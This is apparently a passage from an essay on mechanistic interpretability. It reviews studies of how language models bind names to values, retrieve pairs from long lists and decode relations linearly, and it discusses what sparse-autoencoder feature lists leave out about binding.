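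The argument's generality is also a weakness. If vectors can encode any structure, we learn little about a system's concepts from finding that it uses vectors, since a feature list is also a vector. As Anderson argued about images, a format yields predictions only when combined with a process that operates on it. Researchers have to examine trained networks to find out what they do, because the constructions show only what a network could do.

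### Tags that mark a pair

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave language models short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked which city Bob lived in. They proposed that the model adds a vector, which we can call a tag, to the activation for each name and each country. Alice and France get tags for the first pair, Bob and Thailand get tags for the second, and the model answers by finding the country whose tag matches Bob's.

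To test this, they estimated the difference between the first and second tags by averaging over 500 texts. They then used the difference to swap the tags on the countries, the names or both, in a version of LLaMA with about 30 billion parameters. The table gives the share of answers that agreed with the original text:

| Question about | No change | Countries' tags swapped | Names' tags swapped | Both swapped |
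|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| The second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

When Feng and Steinhardt swapped one set of tags, the model's answers reversed, and when they swapped both sets, the original answers returned. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the model uses the tags. If the reversal were only a side effect of disturbing the activations, disturbing them twice as much by swapping both sets would not have undone it.

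Tags estimated from texts on one subject also worked on another. In texts with three pairs, tags from the same task gave an accuracy of 0.88 and tags from a task about fruits gave 0.80, compared with 0.33 for guessing. Tags from a task whose answers were several tokens long gave only 0.47. Feng and Steinhardt found tags in every sufficiently large model they studied from two model families, but they also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism.

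A model can bind by addition because each token keeps its own activation. The tag for France stays with France, so the model can compare it with the tag for Alice. If the model added all four activations together, the tags would merge into one total and the pairing would be lost, as it was for the square and the circle.

A tag marks which pair a value belongs to, but not which attribute. In these texts each person had only one country, so the task did not require that information. A harder test would describe a lemon with green peel and yellow flesh next to a lime with yellow peel and green flesh. One tag per fruit would not be enough, because the fruit's peel colour and flesh colour would have the same tag.

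### Finding one pair among twenty

Two or three pairs are an easy case. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied lists of 20 groups in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They considered three kinds of information a model might use to retrieve an answer: the position of the right group in the list, the word in the question, or a pointer to the answer itself.

Their method was to copy an activation from one text into another. In a short example, the first text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The second says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. They took the activation at the end of the second text, just before the model retrieved its answer, and put it in the same place in the first text:

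| If the copied activation carries | The model should answer |
|---|---|
| The position "second group" | Jam |
| The name "Ann" | Ale |
| A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| Nothing relevant | Tea |

In a list of 20 groups, position mostly determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers, and many of the rest came from neighbouring groups. The name and the pointer helped to correct this. Models need the pointer because they read from left to right. The activation for "Ann" cannot contain "ale", which comes later, so a model cannot answer "Who loves ale?" by matching words.

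A pointer to "pie" is hard to distinguish from the answer "pie" itself. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used a second text whose answer, "cod", did not appear in the first. When they copied the activation from the second text into the first, the model did not answer "cod", but it did when they copied the activation from one layer later. The earlier activation therefore seems to have contained a pointer to a word that was missing from the first text.

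They combined the three kinds of information in a formula that scores each group *i*:

score(*i*) = *w*·(bell curve around the position) + (a bonus if *i* matches the name) + (a bonus if *i* matches the pointer)

The bell curve is wider in the middle of the list, and the size of each bonus depends on the group's place in the list. They fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, and compared its predictions with the model's answers on held-out cases. A score of 1 means identical probabilities:

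| Description of the model | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All three, with a bell curve for position | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position | 0.85 |
| Name and pointer only | 0.67 |
| Every group equally likely | 0.50 |
| Exact position only | 0.44 |

The fit is impressive, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged over 150 interventions for each combination, which would hide irregular errors. In these results, position behaves like a quality dimension, on which a model confuses nearby groups, while the name and pointer behave more like symbols, which either match or do not. Feng and Steinhardt had similarly found that models confuse tags that lie close together. A network can therefore have some of the structure of a frame and still make the errors expected of a conceptual space.

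Binding became less reliable as Gur-Arieh and colleagues lengthened the text with up to 10,000 tokens of filler. Matching by name weakened, and information about position became less precise in the first half of the list. They suggest this may explain why language models often miss information in the middle of a long text.

### Wrong files and mismatched captions

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) tested language models on practical tasks using tools such as calendars and email. The models never chose the wrong tool, but every model family sometimes applied the right tool to the wrong thing, such as emailing the wrong Alex or rescheduling an internal meeting instead of a launch. This is binding in a looser sense, because some requests were ambiguous and the model should have asked, for example, which document to delete. The errors may come from poor judgement about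 when to ask as well as from failed binding. *Legible Failures* (2026) studies a purer case, errors in retrieving pairs from a text, and looks for ways to detect and repair them.

The problem of the square and the circle may arise more directly in models that match pictures to captions. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, represents pictures and captions as vectors in one space and is trained to place matching pairs close together. If its vector for a caption is close to a sum of vectors for the words, it cannot distinguish "a red square and a blue circle" from "a blue square and a red circle". Training may do little to prevent this, because the objects and colours in a picture are usually enough to pick out its caption from unrelated ones. In 2022 Tristan Thrush and colleagues tested image-text models on Winoground, a set of paired pictures whose captions contain the same words in a different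 order. None of the models did much better than chance. The result shows that a successful image-text model can lack binding, but the models tested are now old, so it does not show that current ones lack it.

### Reading an attribute from an activation

A frame also needs attributes that work as functions, so that COLOUR takes a banana and returns yellow. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such functions in knowledge that a model had learned in training. For each relation, they approximated the model's own calculation by

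value = *W***s** + **b**

where **s** is the activation for the thing, and *W* and **b** are a matrix and a vector estimated from eight examples. They tried 47 relations, including the instruments that musicians play. For 48% of them, the formula gave the same answer as the model for most things. It failed for others, such as a company's chief executive, even though the model knew the answers. They could also run the formula backwards to change an activation, so that the model named a guitar instead of a trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument.

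Later studies extended the result but did not always test whether the model used what they found. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) reports that *W* alone is nearly enough for relations between forms of a word. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on more data and scored them by how highly they ranked the right answer. A probe would score 1 if it always ranked the right answer first and 0.5 if it always ranked it second. Average scores ranged from 0.44 for films to 0.69 for people.

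Successful linear decoding is weak evidence that the model binds values to attributes by multiplying vectors, as tensor products do. We would expect it to work with tensor products, because retrieving a value from them is a linear calculation, but it would work equally well if the model added a colour vector to a taste vector and kept the two in separate subspaces.

Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, asked whether each relation has its own function. They applied the formula for each relation to the things in every other relation and found that many formulas were interchangeable. For example, the formula for a capital city's country extracts much the same property as the formula for a food's country. This would explain why they could also compress the 47 matrices from about 788 million numbers to fewer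 than a million and still decode the answers well.

The overlap is good evidence for reusable attributes, since the model seems to treat "country" alike for cities and foods. But it suggests that these attributes are coarser than those of a frame. Someone born in France who lives in Japan has a country of birth and a country of residence, and a function that extracts only "country" cannot distinguish them. Some of the overlap is also unrelated to meaning. The formula for a word's first letter worked for superlatives, probably because forms like "larger" and "largest" tend to begin with the same letter as "large".

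### What else a frame needs

Binding and attributes are only part of a frame. The table lists the other requirements, with a test for each that uses our lemons:

| Requirement | A possible test | What these studies found |
|---|---|---|
| Binding | Swap the tags of a lemon and a lime, and ask for their colours | Strong evidence in short lists, with errors in long ones |
| Reusable attributes | Apply a formula for peel colour to flesh | Partial evidence, for coarse properties |
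| Constraints | Change a lemon's ripeness and see whether its expected colour changes | Not tested |
| Defaults | Say that one lemon is green, and check that other lemons remain yellow | Typical values are readable, but replacing them was not tested |
| Recursion | Swap two fruits' peel colours without changing their flesh | Not tested |

To test this, researchers have to change a model's activations and trace the effects. Asking the model these questions in words is not enough, because it could produce the correct answer that unripe lemons are green from a stored sentence, without any general link between COLOUR and RIPENESS.

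Constraints would also change how we interpret steering. If a model has a constraint between ripeness and colour, making a lemon less ripe should also make it greener. Researchers usually count such a second change as a failure to isolate a direction, but it could come from the constraint. To tell a constraint from an accidental overlap between directions, a researcher could repeat the change on a fruit that does not change colour as it ripens. An overlap would shift that fruit's colour too.

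Recursion is harder to establish from the existing work on relations. To find the colour of a lemon's peel, a system applies PEEL to the lemon, then COLOUR to the result. The formulas that Hernandez and colleagues found take an activation from the middle of the network and return one from near the end, where the model is about to produce a word, so the output of one formula may not work as the input to another.

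### The same features, different fruit

A sparse autoencoder might correctly find dictionary features for lemon, lime, green and yellow in both "The lemon is green and the lime is yellow" and "The lemon is yellow and the lime is green". If an interpreter lists the active features for each sentence, the two lists will match, even though the sentences give each fruit a different color.

Listing the features separately for each token helps, because "green" comes after "lemon" in one sentence and after "lime" in the other. But the person reading the lists is then inferring the binding from word order, and the model may have bound the words differently. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, swapping the countries' tags reversed nearly all the answers without changing the names or countries, so a list of them would have been the same before and after the swap.

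A dictionary could include features for the tags, but these might be hard to recognize because the texts that activate one could have little in common except that something comes second in a list. Feng and Steinhardt also found that mixtures of tags often work as tags, so an autoencoder might cover the tags' subspace with many features, as it does with the circle that represents days of the week. Even if every feature were labeled perfectly, the interpreter would have to compare tags across tokens to find matches.

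In *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) present a mathematical framework for describing AI models that makes a related distinction between concrete and abstract interpretations. A concrete interpretation gives meanings to particular states, such as "dark" for 0 and "bright" for 1, while an abstract interpretation gives meanings to the model's variables and processes, such as "brightness" for a variable. Labels on dictionary features mostly provide concrete interpretations. When an agent is about to delete a file, these labels might show that "delete" and "old launch plan" are active, but if there are two old launch plans, someone trying to prevent a mistake also needs to know which one the agent has selected.
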